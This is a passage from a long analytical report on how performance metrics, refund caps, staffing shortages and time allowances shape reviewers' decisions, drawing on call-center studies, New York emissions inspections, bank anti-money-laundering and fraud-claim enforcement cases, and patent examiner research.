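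### Passing a difficult caller on

A call center agent who can't solve a problem may transfer the caller to an expert. Review teams, such as those at Hinge and Bumble, similarly escalate difficult cases. A metric that discourages transfers or escalations can therefore change who decides the hardest cases.

*The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes a mid-sized American bank whose managers thought agents differed too much in how often they transferred callers. On calls about trouble getting into online banking, some agents transferred 4 percent and others 37 percent. In April 2018 the bank introduced a scorecard that affected agents' bonuses and shifts and included transfers in its productivity score.

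*Call Transfer Scorecards* (Hathaway, 2022) gives the formula for an agent's monthly productivity score, which is the average of her points per call. Every call starts with 80 points. She can earn up to 20 more by solving or transferring it in less than 85 percent of the average handle time for that type of call. If she transfers it, she loses 20 points, however long she took.

| What the agent does | Points for the call |
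|---|---|
| Solves it quickly | up to 100 |
| Solves it slowly | 80 |
| Transfers it quickly | up to 80 |
| Transfers it slowly | 60 |

The managers wanted agents to keep the short problems and quickly transfer the long ones. The formula encourages quick transfers only for problems that an agent is sure she can't solve. If she thinks she may eventually solve the problem, a quick transfer can at best score the same as a slow solution. Once she has passed the 85 percent mark, she loses 20 points by transferring and none by continuing, even if the caller would be better off with an expert.

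The median agent transferred 13.6 percent of online banking calls in the six months before the change and 8.9 percent in the six months after it. Hathaway calls the scorecard "pretty effective", and by the bank's own aim it was. But the figures don't show whether agents learned to solve about five more problems in every hundred calls or kept five more people on the line who needed somebody else.

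Hathaway and colleagues simulated the job in an online game to test whether penalizing transfers makes people transfer too rarely. Each customer request had a 50 percent chance of being solved at the first attempt, which took 10 units of time. If that failed, the player could transfer the request or make a second attempt, which took longer but always worked. A solved request earned 100 points, and the round ended when the player ran out of time. Some players also lost 10 points for each transfer.

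The best strategy in the game is the one that earns the most points per unit of time. If a second attempt takes 25 units and transfers carry no penalty, a player who always transfers averages 50 points every 10 units, or 5 per unit. A player who always carries on averages 100 points every 22.5 units, or 4.44 per unit, so transferring earns 12.5 percent more. If a second attempt takes 30 units and each transfer carries a 10-point penalty, transferring earns 4.5 points per unit and carrying on earns 4, so the advantage is still 12.5 percent.

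Players transferred 65 percent of the unsolved requests in the version without the penalty and 55 percent in the version with it, although a player who cared only about points would treat the two versions alike. Hathaway and colleagues used data from all seven versions of the game and 273 players to estimate that, when both choices paid the same, the penalty reduced transfers by 14.4 percentage points more than the lost earnings could explain.

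Hathaway and colleagues think the most likely reason for this is a mental shortcut, in which people faced with a complicated pay scheme see a penalty and avoid whatever triggers it. Neither a dislike of losses nor short-sightedness fully explained the result. When transferring was the better choice by roughly a quarter, the gap between the two groups shrank to two percentage points. In a second experiment, with 121 players and no penalty, another customer was waiting when some of the requests arrived. Players transferred more often in those cases, by about as much as the payoffs justified, so they responded better to information about the queue than players had to a small fine.

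The fine was small, since ten points were worth one cent, and there was no real customer on the line. Agents who work under a scorecard for months might learn to weigh it properly. Still, the result is a warning for safety teams that mark reviewers down for escalating, because those reviewers may start deciding cases they know they should escalate. The overreaction was largest in close calls.

### Bonuses for satisfied customers

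A satisfaction score seems like a good remedy for these problems because it lets callers report agents who cut them off or brush them aside. Two studies tested what happens when a company pays for satisfied customers or solved problems, and in both, most of the effects did not show up in the average.

*When the Going Gets Tough, Do the Incentivized Get Going?* (2026) reports a six-week experiment in the live-chat service of a Fortune Global 100 company. The company offered agents a bonus only for resolving cases it had classed as difficult. Agents handled several randomly assigned chats at once, some difficult and some easy.

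| Type of case | Bonus available | Change in customer satisfaction | Change in repeat contacts about the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| All difficult cases | yes | +5.8% | −3% |
| The most difficult of these | yes | −24.3% | +1.1% |
| Easy cases | no | +8.5% | −6.7% |

If the company had checked only the first row, it would have seen a modest success. But suppose one difficult case in ten belonged to the hardest group, and all customers would otherwise have been about equally satisfied. For the average to rise by 5.8 percent, satisfaction in the other nine cases would have had to rise by about 9 percent, while customers with the worst problems got much worse service than before.

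The study's explanation is that agents put their effort where they had a fair chance of earning the bonus. They gave more attention to hard cases that looked solvable and less to those that looked hopeless. This pattern was stronger among more capable agents and those with heavier workloads.

The improvement in easy cases is more surprising because, under the multitask argument, agents should neglect work that earns no bonus. Perhaps they spent some of the time they took away from hopeless cases on easy ones, or handled easy chats efficiently to leave time for the ones that paid. Either way, the label "difficult" covered cases that agents saw as very different. The moderators in India similarly picked out quick items and left complex ones waiting, but this study had a control group.

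*Making the right call* (Clemens and Sauermann, 2025) studies a bonus tied to customers' ratings at the call center of a multinational telephone company in the Netherlands. Until 2011, team leaders graded each agent once a year, usually giving most weight to handle time and customer satisfaction. From April 2011, agents who qualified could earn a quarterly bonus of up to 12 percent of their wages, based only on customers' ratings.

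The company phoned back randomly chosen customers and asked how likely they were, after that contact, to recommend it to family and friends, on a scale from 0 to 10. It then calculated a net promoter score, a very common measure, by subtracting the share of customers who answered 0 to 6 from the share who answered 9 or 10. Turning an 8 into a 9 raises an agent's score as much as turning a 6 into a 7, but calming a furious caller from 0 to 6 doesn't raise it at all. An agent who understood this would put her effort into callers who were already nearly delighted.

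Clemens and Sauermann compared agents who became eligible for the individual bonus with agents who instead got a bonus based on their department's ratings. Across all 388 agents, the individual bonus had no measurable effect on ratings. They then split the agents at the median of a skill index based on their earlier ratings and speed. Ratings of the more skilled half rose by about 11 percent, and their calls took no longer. Ratings of the less skilled half did not improve, and in several of the study's checks they fell. This half's calls became 38 seconds longer, on an average of just under six minutes, so ten of these agents now handled about as many calls as nine had before.

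The less skilled agents may have been trying hard to please callers without knowing how, or they may have relaxed about speed once it no longer earned them anything. The data fit both explanations. Agents also cut their working hours by about an hour and a half a week relative to their contracted hours, possibly because they feared that tiredness would lower their ratings.

Luck must have played a large part in who got the individual bonus. Before the change, 21 percent of customers gave a 9 or 10 and 44 percent gave 6 or less. An agent needed at least 60 ratings a quarter to qualify. With 60 ratings and those shares, sampling error alone would typically move her score by about 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale that Clemens and Sauermann use. The thresholds for the upper bonus levels were only 0.025 apart, so an agent near the top could gain or lose two levels in a quarter without changing how she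 worked.

In both studies, the company mostly wanted the same outcomes that pleased customers, such as getting a phone working again. When an account is under review for fraud, the account holder and the company want different outcomes.

### When the customer is also the one under inspection

The threshold model from the beginning can include a satisfaction score. A successful appeal hurts a reviewer mainly when she was wrong to remove something. A bad rating can also follow a removal that was right, because few people are grateful to a company for deleting their post. Suppose the person whose post she judges also rates her, and each removal costs her *s* in expected bad ratings, whether or not it was justified. She then removes a post only when

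*p* > (*a* + *s* + *t_r* − *t_l*) / (*a* + *b*).

With *a* = *b* = 10, equal effort and *s* = 4, her threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7. At *s* = 10 it reaches 1, and she stops removing posts. If the company instead surveys the person who reported the post, she gets bad ratings when she leaves it up, and with *s* = 4 her threshold falls to 0.3. A satisfaction score should therefore make reviewers more lenient or harsher depending on who fills in the survey.

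The best evidence that such pressure changes real decisions comes from car inspections. New York State licenses private garages to check whether cars meet emissions rules. The car's owner wants a pass, chooses the garage and can go to another one next year. The state sets the test fee, so garages can't compete on price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at more than 11,000 garages to see whether those with more competitors nearby passed more cars.

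A garage that fails a car risks losing the owner's repair business. The test brings in about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, while the owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee might spend more than $2,200 a year on service and repairs. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back to the same garage the following year.

Bennett and colleagues found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's age, mileage, make and model, and for the neighborhood. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so with each additional competitor, a little over one in a hundred of the cars that would have failed passed instead.

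A difference that small could have many causes, and the study is valuable mainly because it rules out causes other than competition. Some facilities test only their own fleet's vehicles, such as a city's or a university's, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Luxury car owners are less likely to switch garages when others are nearby, and competition had no significant effect on whether their cars passed. New garages, which badly needed customers, responded to each competitor about four times as strongly as established ones did.

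Cars built before 2001 provide the clearest sign of cheating. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer just before the test. This also resets several indicators, which stay unset until someone has driven the car for a while. The test allowed two unset indicators in cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, so the trick worked much better on the older ones. Each competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. If competition had only led garages to make better repairs, newer cars should have passed more often too.

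Bennett and colleagues had no independent test of the same cars, so they infer leniency from these patterns. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* supports this inference. It found that the number of emissions readings dropped suddenly right at the legal limit. Accurate readings from many cars should fall just above a limit roughly as often as just below it. When the state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

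Inspectors don't get satisfaction scores, however, and they earn almost all their pay as hourly wages. Undercover operations found few bribes to individual inspectors, and earlier research found that inspectors who changed jobs adapted to the pass rate of their new garage. The pressure seems to act on the business, which then influences its staff. A satisfaction score linked to pay would put that pressure directly on the person making the decision, and could plausibly have a larger effect. But unlike car owners, who can shop for a lenient inspector, social network users can't choose who reviews their posts. In that respect a platform's reviewer is closer to the fleet inspector, whose pass rate didn't rise.

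### A ceiling on refunds

Some metrics dictate part of an agent's decision rather than just influencing it. Arise supplies large brands with agents who work from home as independent contractors. ProPublica obtained the contract that one of them, a woman in Florida, signed in 2015 to help AT&T customers with their bills. It set 25 performance measures, and missing any one of them was a breach for which Arise could end her job.

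One measure allowed the agent to offer a credit on a customer's bill at most once in every 15 calls. Another required her refunds and deductions to average less than $2.50 per call, even if she had decided the customer was owed the money. Suppose she takes 30 calls in a shift, and AT&T has overcharged three of the callers by $20 each. The $60 total is under her $75 limit, but she can give only two credits, so the third caller may get nothing, even with the strongest claim, because the other two called first.

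Once this agent has used up her credits, granting another puts her job at risk, so it hardly matters how sure she is that the caller deserves one. Any errors the ceiling causes are refusals to pay people who are owed money.

A company has a legitimate reason to watch refunds, because an agent who depends on good ratings can give refunds to get them. A ceiling limits how much she can give away, but it is a clumsy control. If a billing error affects thousands of customers on the same day, the share of callers who deserve a credit may jump from one in 20 to one in two, while the limit stays at one in 15. Auditing a sample of refunds would catch an agent who is too generous without forcing an honest one to refuse credits that callers deserve.

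ProPublica's evidence is a contract, which proves the rule existed. It is unknown how often agents refused justified credits because of the rule, or how strictly Arise enforced it. Arise declined to comment on specific cases but said it clearly sets out the requirements of each job.

The same company's agents also had to worry about ratings. One was answering calls for eBay when a fault on the site took down sellers' auctions. She couldn't restore the listings because she had no access to eBay's systems, so the sellers shouted at her. A few weeks later she lost her job because her satisfaction scores had fallen sharply. A reviewer could be in a similar position if she correctly applied an unpopular rule that somebody else had written.

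### Satisfaction scores in online safety teams

There is very little direct evidence on how satisfaction scores affect decisions in online safety teams, and no published study seems to have compared reviewers' decisions with and without such a score. Companies do seem to connect moderation with customer satisfaction. WebPurify's *From Friction to Flow*, a marketing publication from a moderation vendor, advertises examples of moderation systems that raised satisfaction scores and reduced customer losses. TSPA includes account closures in its list of trust and safety data and says one possible cause is a penalty the user considers unfair. A company can track satisfaction scores and account closures without showing either to reviewers, and neither source examines whether these figures influence decisions.

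The argument for expecting leniency therefore rests on the car inspections and on the incentive itself. It is strongest where the same person talks to the customer and decides the case, as when a marketplace's support agent rules on a seller's suspension, and weakest in a large moderation queue, where the user never learns who made the decision and may never get a survey. The New York figures don't indicate how large the effect would be in either setting.

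A company that rates reviewers on user satisfaction could check whether its scores reward leaving posts up. Suppose 10 percent of users are satisfied after a removal and 80 percent are satisfied when their post stays up. A reviewer who removes 20 posts in 100 gets a satisfaction score of 66 percent. If she removes only 10, her score rises to 73 percent, even though she is no more polite and explains her decisions no better. Comparing reviewers' scores separately for removals and for posts left up would take away most of that reward. Among users who lost a post, her rating would then depend mainly on how well she explained the decision.

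## Bank fraud and money-laundering alerts under staffing limits and backlogs

A bank's software checks far more payments than its staff could read, so someone, usually a manager, has to decide which ones reach a reviewer. Managers at three large banks in the United States made this decision so badly that the authorities intervened. U.S. Bank and TD Bank left suspicious payments unexamined to save money. Bank of America, overwhelmed by fraud claims during the pandemic, let a filter refuse many of them without an investigation, and honest people lost access to their unemployment benefits.

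The official orders in these cases quote internal memos and test results that companies rarely publish. But the agencies that issued them were building cases against the banks and had little reason to record what the banks did well.

### From an alert to a report, and from a claim to a refund

American banks have to report suspected money laundering. Their software checks payments against a set of rules and produces an alert when a payment matches one. A rule might look for several cash deposits just under $10,000, because a bank must report any cash transaction above that amount. A reviewer, whom banks call an analyst or investigator, then closes the alert, passes it on for deeper investigation or files a suspicious activity report. The reports go to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that also fines banks for failing to file them. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty*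 (2024) against TD Bank, a bank generally has to file within 30 days of first noticing the suspicious facts. It must report sums of at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect laundering, even without proof.

A fraud claim starts when a customer tells her bank that she didn't make a transaction, such as a $400 withdrawal. The bank has ten business days to find out whether she is right. It can compare the cash machine's location with her usual habits, watch the camera footage and call her. It can take 45 calendar days if it returns the money to her account in the meantime, and 90 days for some claims, such as those about card purchases in shops. It then either lets her keep the money or refuses the claim. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Consent Order* (2022) against Bank of America sets out these deadlines.

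A shortage of reviewers affects money-laundering alerts and fraud claims differently. If nobody reviews an alert, no report reaches FinCEN, and any laundering becomes a missed violation. The bank still has to pay or refuse a fraud claim that nobody has reviewed, and refusing an honest claimant is the banking equivalent of a wrong removal.

### U.S. Bank's alert caps

For much of the period from 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank had only 25 to 30 people investigating money laundering. By 2012 it had more than $340 billion in assets. The bank's parent company accepted these facts as true in a 2018 settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice.

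One of U.S. Bank's tools scored transactions every month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the software vendor's advice, the bank had the tool produce a fixed number of alerts, instead of following the standard practice of reviewing everything above a cutoff score. The number fell from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. Under a fixed number, a customer's chance of a review depends on what other customers are doing. With a limit of 500, a transfer that ranks 450th in a quiet month and gets a review would not get one in a busy month if it ranked 700th.

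Internal memos usually justified the cuts as a way to free investigators for a second tool, a set of 22 rules called queries, which was better at finding suspicious activity. The trade would have been sensible if the bank had worked through the query alerts, but it also capped the six queries that produced the most of them. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers (possibly with some duplicates) triggered alerts for wire transfers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

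From at least 2007, the bank tested whether the caps were causing it to miss suspicious activity. Staff investigated a sample of alerts from just below the cutoff, which nobody would normally have opened. If almost none had led to a report, the cutoff would have been about right. By October 2009, 17 of 47 such alerts had led to one. The memo with these figures gives the rate as 26 percent, but 17 of 47 is 36 percent. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 24 to 50 percent, and even 24 percent means about one report for every four extra reviews. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests put the past year's rate at 30 to 80 percent across four queries. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives the average as 50 percent.

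The committee that set the cutoffs wanted to lower them but had nobody to investigate the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The reason given in the minutes was that most of the customers in question would eventually rise above the cutoff anyway, but fewer than half had done so in the small sample behind this claim. According to the settlement, the bank actually stopped because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to deal with. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see them.

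A new head of the program arrived in July 2012 and soon ordered an end to the monthly limit on the scoring tool. In February 2013 the bank switched to cutoff scores, but it chose scores that would produce about 500 alerts a month, and the monthly total stayed between 380 and 610. The new settings used the recommended kind of cutoff, so an inspector would have had to ask how the bank chose the scores to discover that they still reflected staffing.

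The bank later reviewed about six months of past transactions without the caps and with wider coverage. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 reports, on transactions worth $719 million. The rate was one report for every 11 alerts, far lower than in the tests. The wider coverage may explain some of the difference. The tests also sampled only alerts close to the cutoff, where the strongest unopened cases should be, while the later review included alerts far below it. The tests were good evidence that the cutoff was too high, but applying their report rate to all the alerts would have greatly overestimated what the bank could find.

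The bank really was short of staff. Spread over six months and 30 investigators, the extra alerts would have added about six per person per working day. The bank eventually ended the shortage by hiring, and by the time of the settlement, 228 employees' duties included investigating alerts.

Under another rule, the queries excluded an account for 90 days after it triggered an alert, however suspicious its activity became and even if the first alert had led to a report. According to FinCEN, a limited review of three queries in 2013 concluded that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

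### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank expected every department to keep the same budget from year to year, a policy managers called the "flat cost paradigm". According to the criminal charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), the bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering program in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose about 26 percent.

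From January 2018 to April 2024, TD's software failed to screen 92 percent of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, or 74 percent of the total value. The flat budget doesn't explain all of this, since the main exclusions go back to about 2011 and many of the unscreened payments were low-risk. According to FinCEN, TD wrongly failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

The budget's effect is easier to see in the changes that managers allowed. At one meeting about high-risk countries, they approved only changes that would not increase the number of alerts, so staff could remove countries from the list but not add any. For the ATM rules, adding every country that TD itself considered high-risk would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250 percent. TD has admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admits nor denies the rest of FinCEN's findings.

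Some monitoring was unlikely to catch much. TD added Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, to two rules designed for wire transfers. The rules looked for roughly $10,000 moving within five days, but Zelle limited personal customers to $10,000 in 30 days. TD expected the rules to produce fewer than ten alerts a month. With them in place, it told the OCC that it monitored Zelle.

TD's early adjustments to its rules also focused on the share of alerts that ended in a report, which is a poor guide to whether a cutoff is right. Suppose 1,000 alerts lead to 100 reports, a rate of 10 percent. If a higher cutoff leaves 400 alerts and 80 reports, the rate doubles to 20 percent and the work falls by more than half, but the bank now misses 20 cases it used to catch and could find them only by testing below the cutoff.

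TD's managers knew this. In 2018 one of them told an oversight committee that TD did a lot of work below each threshold, unlike another American bank, whose description matches U.S. Bank, that had just settled with the Justice Department. By then TD had effectively stopped its own tests, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested only one of about 40 rules.

TD's investigators also fell behind, with a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018. Overtime and new staff cleared it in 2020, but working through the old alerts created a second queue, because investigators found more customers whose accounts the bank ought to close. Until about the summer of 2019, a single employee reviewed closure requests for retail accounts. From 2018 to 2021, customers whose accounts were awaiting closure received more than $5 billion. A manager judging the investigators by their alert backlog would have seen a success,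 even though many of the customers they had caught were still moving money.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

Bank of America issued prepaid cards for unemployment benefits and other payments in 12 states. Cardholders' fraud claims surged in the summer of 2020. According to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, identity thieves were targeting people with genuine accounts, but criminals who had obtained benefits themselves were also filing false claims to get more. Paying every claim would have given those criminals more money.

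On September 28 the bank began running these claims through an automated filter with three indicators. It automatically refused any claim that met at least one of them, without checking camera footage or making a phone call. It generally froze the account too, so the cardholder couldn't spend her benefits or receive new ones. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of individual accounts, which the volume made "unmanageable".

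The legal deadlines may have made automatic refusal more attractive. A bank that can't finish an investigation in ten business days has to return the disputed money while it keeps investigating, and a fraudster can spend that money before the investigation ends. If the bank refuses the claim, the deadline no longer applies and the bank pays nothing that day. However, the CFPB doesn't make this argument, and it found that the bank missed the deadlines in some cases.

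By June 2021 the filter had wrongly refused about 188,000 claims, according to the CFPB. A few of these claimants may not have been entitled to the money, since the order excuses the bank from compensating people whom a state later finds ineligible for benefits. There is also no figure for how many fraudulent claims the filter stopped, so we can't calculate an error rate.

In California the bank also applied the filter to claims it had already investigated and paid. It reversed more than 11,000 of those decisions and took the money back. Some of the original decisions may have been wrong, because investigators had made them during the same surge. But the bank replaced them with the results of a filter that, unlike an investigator, couldn't look at footage or talk to the cardholder. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected these reversals only for people who asked.

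To unfreeze an account, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment department, which was hard to reach. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 calls each, and in August it answered and resolved 1 percent of its calls. Until March 2021 the bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. Under these conditions, a low overturn rate would have reflected the difficulty of getting through by phone more than the accuracy of the filter.

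Bank of America neither admitted nor denied the findings. It agreed to pay a $100 million penalty to the CFPB, and the OCC fined it another $125 million, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Fines Large National Bank*. The CFPB's order bars the bank from denying these claims or freezing these accounts based on the filter's result alone.

U.S. Bank and Bank of America both had too few reviewers. As a result, U.S. Bank took too little action against suspicious customers, while Bank of America took too much against honest ones. Each bank handled unreviewed cases in the way that cost it least at the time.

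### Fear of fines and too many reports

The threat of penalties can also make banks report too much, which is known as defensive reporting. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models a bank that pays a fine if the authorities prosecute a launderer it failed to report, but pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. (One bank falsely reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.) In the threshold model from the beginning, *a* is then zero, and the bank reports whenever

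*p* > (*t_r* − *t_l*) / *b*.

Here *t_r* − *t_l* is the extra cost of filing a report, and *b* is the bank's expected penalty for not reporting a launderer. As the penalty grows, the threshold approaches zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of a bank's 10,000 transactions are money laundering. A warning sign appears in 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the innocent ones, so it flags 180 laundering transactions and 980 innocent ones. Each report costs the bank $50, and the authorities catch 5 percent of unreported launderers.

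With a fine of $100,000, failing to report a transaction costs the bank $776 on average if it has the warning sign and $11 if it doesn't. The bank reports only the 1,160 transactions with the sign, and about one report in six is right. If the fine rises to $1 million, failing to report a transaction without the sign costs $113 on average, which is more than the cost of a report. The bank then reports all 10,000 transactions, and investigators can't tell from the reports where to start.

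Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $100 would raise the cost of a report to $150, and the bank would go back to reporting only transactions with the warning sign, even if the fine stayed at $1 million. The model also implies that fines should be lower for more harmful kinds of laundering, because the authorities already put more effort into investigating those, so a bank that fails to report them is more likely to get caught.

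The evidence for defensive reporting is mixed. Takáts points out that American fines and reports had both risen while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. But prosecutions can fall for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used detailed official data from Italy in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* to estimate how on-site inspections affected banks' reporting. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones. But banks may respond differently to larger fines than to inspections, and a bank that has been reporting too little still has useful reports to file.

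U.S. Bank and TD Bank reported too little despite the threat of fines, which is compatible with Takáts's model. In that model, a bank must spend money monitoring a transaction before reporting it. A bank can therefore save money by opening few alerts and still report almost everything doubtful among those it opens.

This possibility makes the test results at U.S. Bank harder to interpret. If its investigators filed reports defensively, they would have done so for the test alerts too. The 50 percent rate means that investigators thought half of those alerts were worth reporting, but the share that involved a crime could be much lower. Many of the 2,121 late reports that the bank filed under a regulator's order may not have involved a crime either.

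### Errors in the queue and errors by reviewers

In these cases, most of the known errors happened before a reviewer made any decision. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's customers are laundering money, the software sends 400 of them to reviewers, and the reviewers report 360. The reviewers have missed 10 percent of the launderers they saw, but the bank has missed 64 percent of the total. A quality score reflects only the reviewers' misses, because auditors check cases that somebody has decided. Retraining the reviewers could catch at most 40 more launderers, because the software never sent them the other 600. The bank also has no labels for those 600.

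Managers can also change how reviewers decide. According to FinCEN, when a senior executive at TD called the backlog "really concerning" in 2019, the global head of the anti-money-laundering program responded in part with a plan to "scale back review or investigative rigor". The effect on reviewers' decisions is unclear.

In April 2011, cash withdrawals triggered an alert at U.S. Bank on an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, who ran an illegal payday lending business. An analyst found 17 withdrawals of up to $250,000 and asked the branch to explain them. A branch employee was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". On June 6 the analyst sent the questions to another division. With the 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst then closed the alert without a report and without waiting for the answer, which came on June 7.

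The deadline seems to have favored closing the alert, although filing a report would also have met it. Closing it was probably less work, since a report would have had to describe activity that nobody had explained. But more time might not have helped, because the bank, like the garages in New York, had a profitable customer to lose. The June 7 reply gave no explanation for the cash and repeatedly mentioned the bank's long relationship with the family. The bank also had better chances to report later. News reports exposed Tucker's business in September 2011, but the bank didn't file its first report on accounts he controlled until November 2013.

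A bank can use two samples to separate errors caused by the alert cutoff from errors made by reviewers. For the first, it can investigate a sample of alerts from below the cutoff, as U.S. Bank did until 2012. For the second, it can give a sample of closed alerts to another reviewer who doesn't know the first decision and has no deadline.

An experiment could also measure how time pressure affects fraud analysts. It could build on the design used in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) and *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). Both studies compare the decisions analysts make when they see only the transaction data, the data and a model's fraud score, or the data, the score and an explanation of the score. The 2022 experiment used three professional analysts.

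These conditions vary what analysts see but not their workload, so they can't show the effect of a quota. A bank could test that effect by randomly assigning a strict time limit to half the transactions. If it later learned which transactions were fraudulent, it could count how many legitimate payments the analysts declined and how much fraud they approved, with and without the limit. It could also check whether hurried analysts follow the model's score more often.

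*How can I choose an explainer?* also tests whether a score or an explanation makes analysts agree with each other more. Agreement could increase even if the score they all follow is wrong.

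## Patent examiners given less time per application

Each time the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) promotes a patent examiner, it expects her to finish an application in fewer hours. This is close to an unintended version of an experiment that a bank could run on its fraud analysts. Two law professors, Frakes and Wasserman, used these promotions in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017) to estimate how time affects an examiner's decisions.

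The patent study isolates the effect of time much better than the studies of content moderators do. The researchers know how many hours the patent office allowed for each application, can compare the same examiner's decisions before and after a cut in those hours, and can check many of those decisions against the ones made by patent offices abroad.

### Why granting is the quicker decision

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for up to 20 years. A patent examiner decides whether an application meets the law's requirements. The invention must be new, not obvious and of a kind that the law allows to be patented, and the application must describe it clearly. Granting a patent on an old idea is the equivalent of missing a violation, and refusing one on a good new idea is the equivalent of a wrong removal.

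An examiner spends an average of about 19 hours on an application. She reads it, searches earlier patents and publications (known as prior art) for anything similar, writes to the applicant and deals with the reply. The law presumes that the application is valid, so she has to grant the patent unless she can set out a reason to reject it.

Suppose someone applies to patent a bicycle lamp powered by the pedals. To show that the lamp isn't new, the examiner needs a single earlier document that describes all of it. To show that it's obvious, she might need one document about the lamp, another about the generator, and an argument that any competent engineer would have combined them, so obviousness rejections are especially slow to write. Granting the patent takes almost no written justification. Even a vague rejection takes longer, and she will have to read any reply it prompts.

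A shortage of time can raise the grant rate in two ways. In the threshold model, rejecting takes longer than granting, so an examiner in a hurry has to be surer before rejecting. She may also stop searching before she finds the document that would have justified a rejection, and so have to grant the patent even if she suspects that the idea is old. The study measures the two effects together.

### Following examiners through their promotions

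Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onward that had reached a final outcome by July 2012. About 9,000 examiners handled them. The study covers examiners at grades GS-7 to GS-14 on the federal pay scale, and each promotion cuts the hours an examiner is given per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent.

Simply comparing senior examiners with junior ones would be misleading, because the people who stay long enough to become senior may have been generous from the start. The study instead compares each examiner with herself, using a regression that in simplified form is

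*grant* = *examiner* + *year* + *grade* + *experience* + *error*.

Here *grant* is 1 if the examiner granted the patent and 0 if she didn't. The *examiner* term accounts for her usual tendency to grant patents, and the *year* term accounts for changes that affected the whole office. The *grade* term matters most because the hours she gets per application depend on her grade. The study can separate the effect of grade from that of experience because examiners are promoted at different speeds.

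| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (points) | Rise with added experience controls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
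| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

In the paper, the gap in grant rates between the lowest and highest grades is 18.6 percentage points, or nearly 28 percent, apparently measured against the average grant rate of 68 percent. Secondary accounts put it at 20 or 29 percent. The 20 percent seems to come from the paper's separate estimate that if every examiner had as much time as a GS-7, the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points, or nearly 20 percent, and it would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

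The last column, which ends at 10.3 points or 15 percent, is the more cautious estimate of the effect of time. Only 16 percent of examiners stay at GS-7 for more than a year, so most get less time per application while they are still learning the job. With the added controls, much of the early rise is attributed to learning. In *Comments on Examination Time Goals* (2017), submitted to the patent office, Frakes and Wasserman warn that it is very hard to separate the effects of experience and promotion at the lower grades.

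The effect of time is easier to separate from those of experience and pay at higher grades, where examiners often spend years with the same hours per application while their pay keeps rising. If experience or pay made examiners more generous, their grant rates would keep climbing during those years. Instead, the rates eventually fell, and from her ninth year at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was more than 5 percentage points lower than when she first reached the grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to write better rejections, until the next promotion leaves them less time to do so.

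The effect of a single promotion is clearest for the move to GS-14. Among examiners whom the study could follow for at least four years before and after that promotion, grant rates were flat or falling before it, rose by 1.8 points in the two years after it, and then didn't change significantly. The promotion cuts the hours per application by only about 7 percent. If every 7 percent cut had the same effect, halving the hours would raise the grant rate by about 17 points, which is within the study's range of 10 to 19.

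### Weaker searches and weaker patents

If time is the cause, the most time-consuming work should decline most. Obviousness accounts for about 45 percent of the grounds on which examiners reject applications. With experience held constant, that share was 4.6 points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. The examiner's share of the prior art listed in granted patents, which averages 55 percent, was also 2 points lower at GS-14. This second share is a crude measure of effort because it would also fall if applicants listed more documents.

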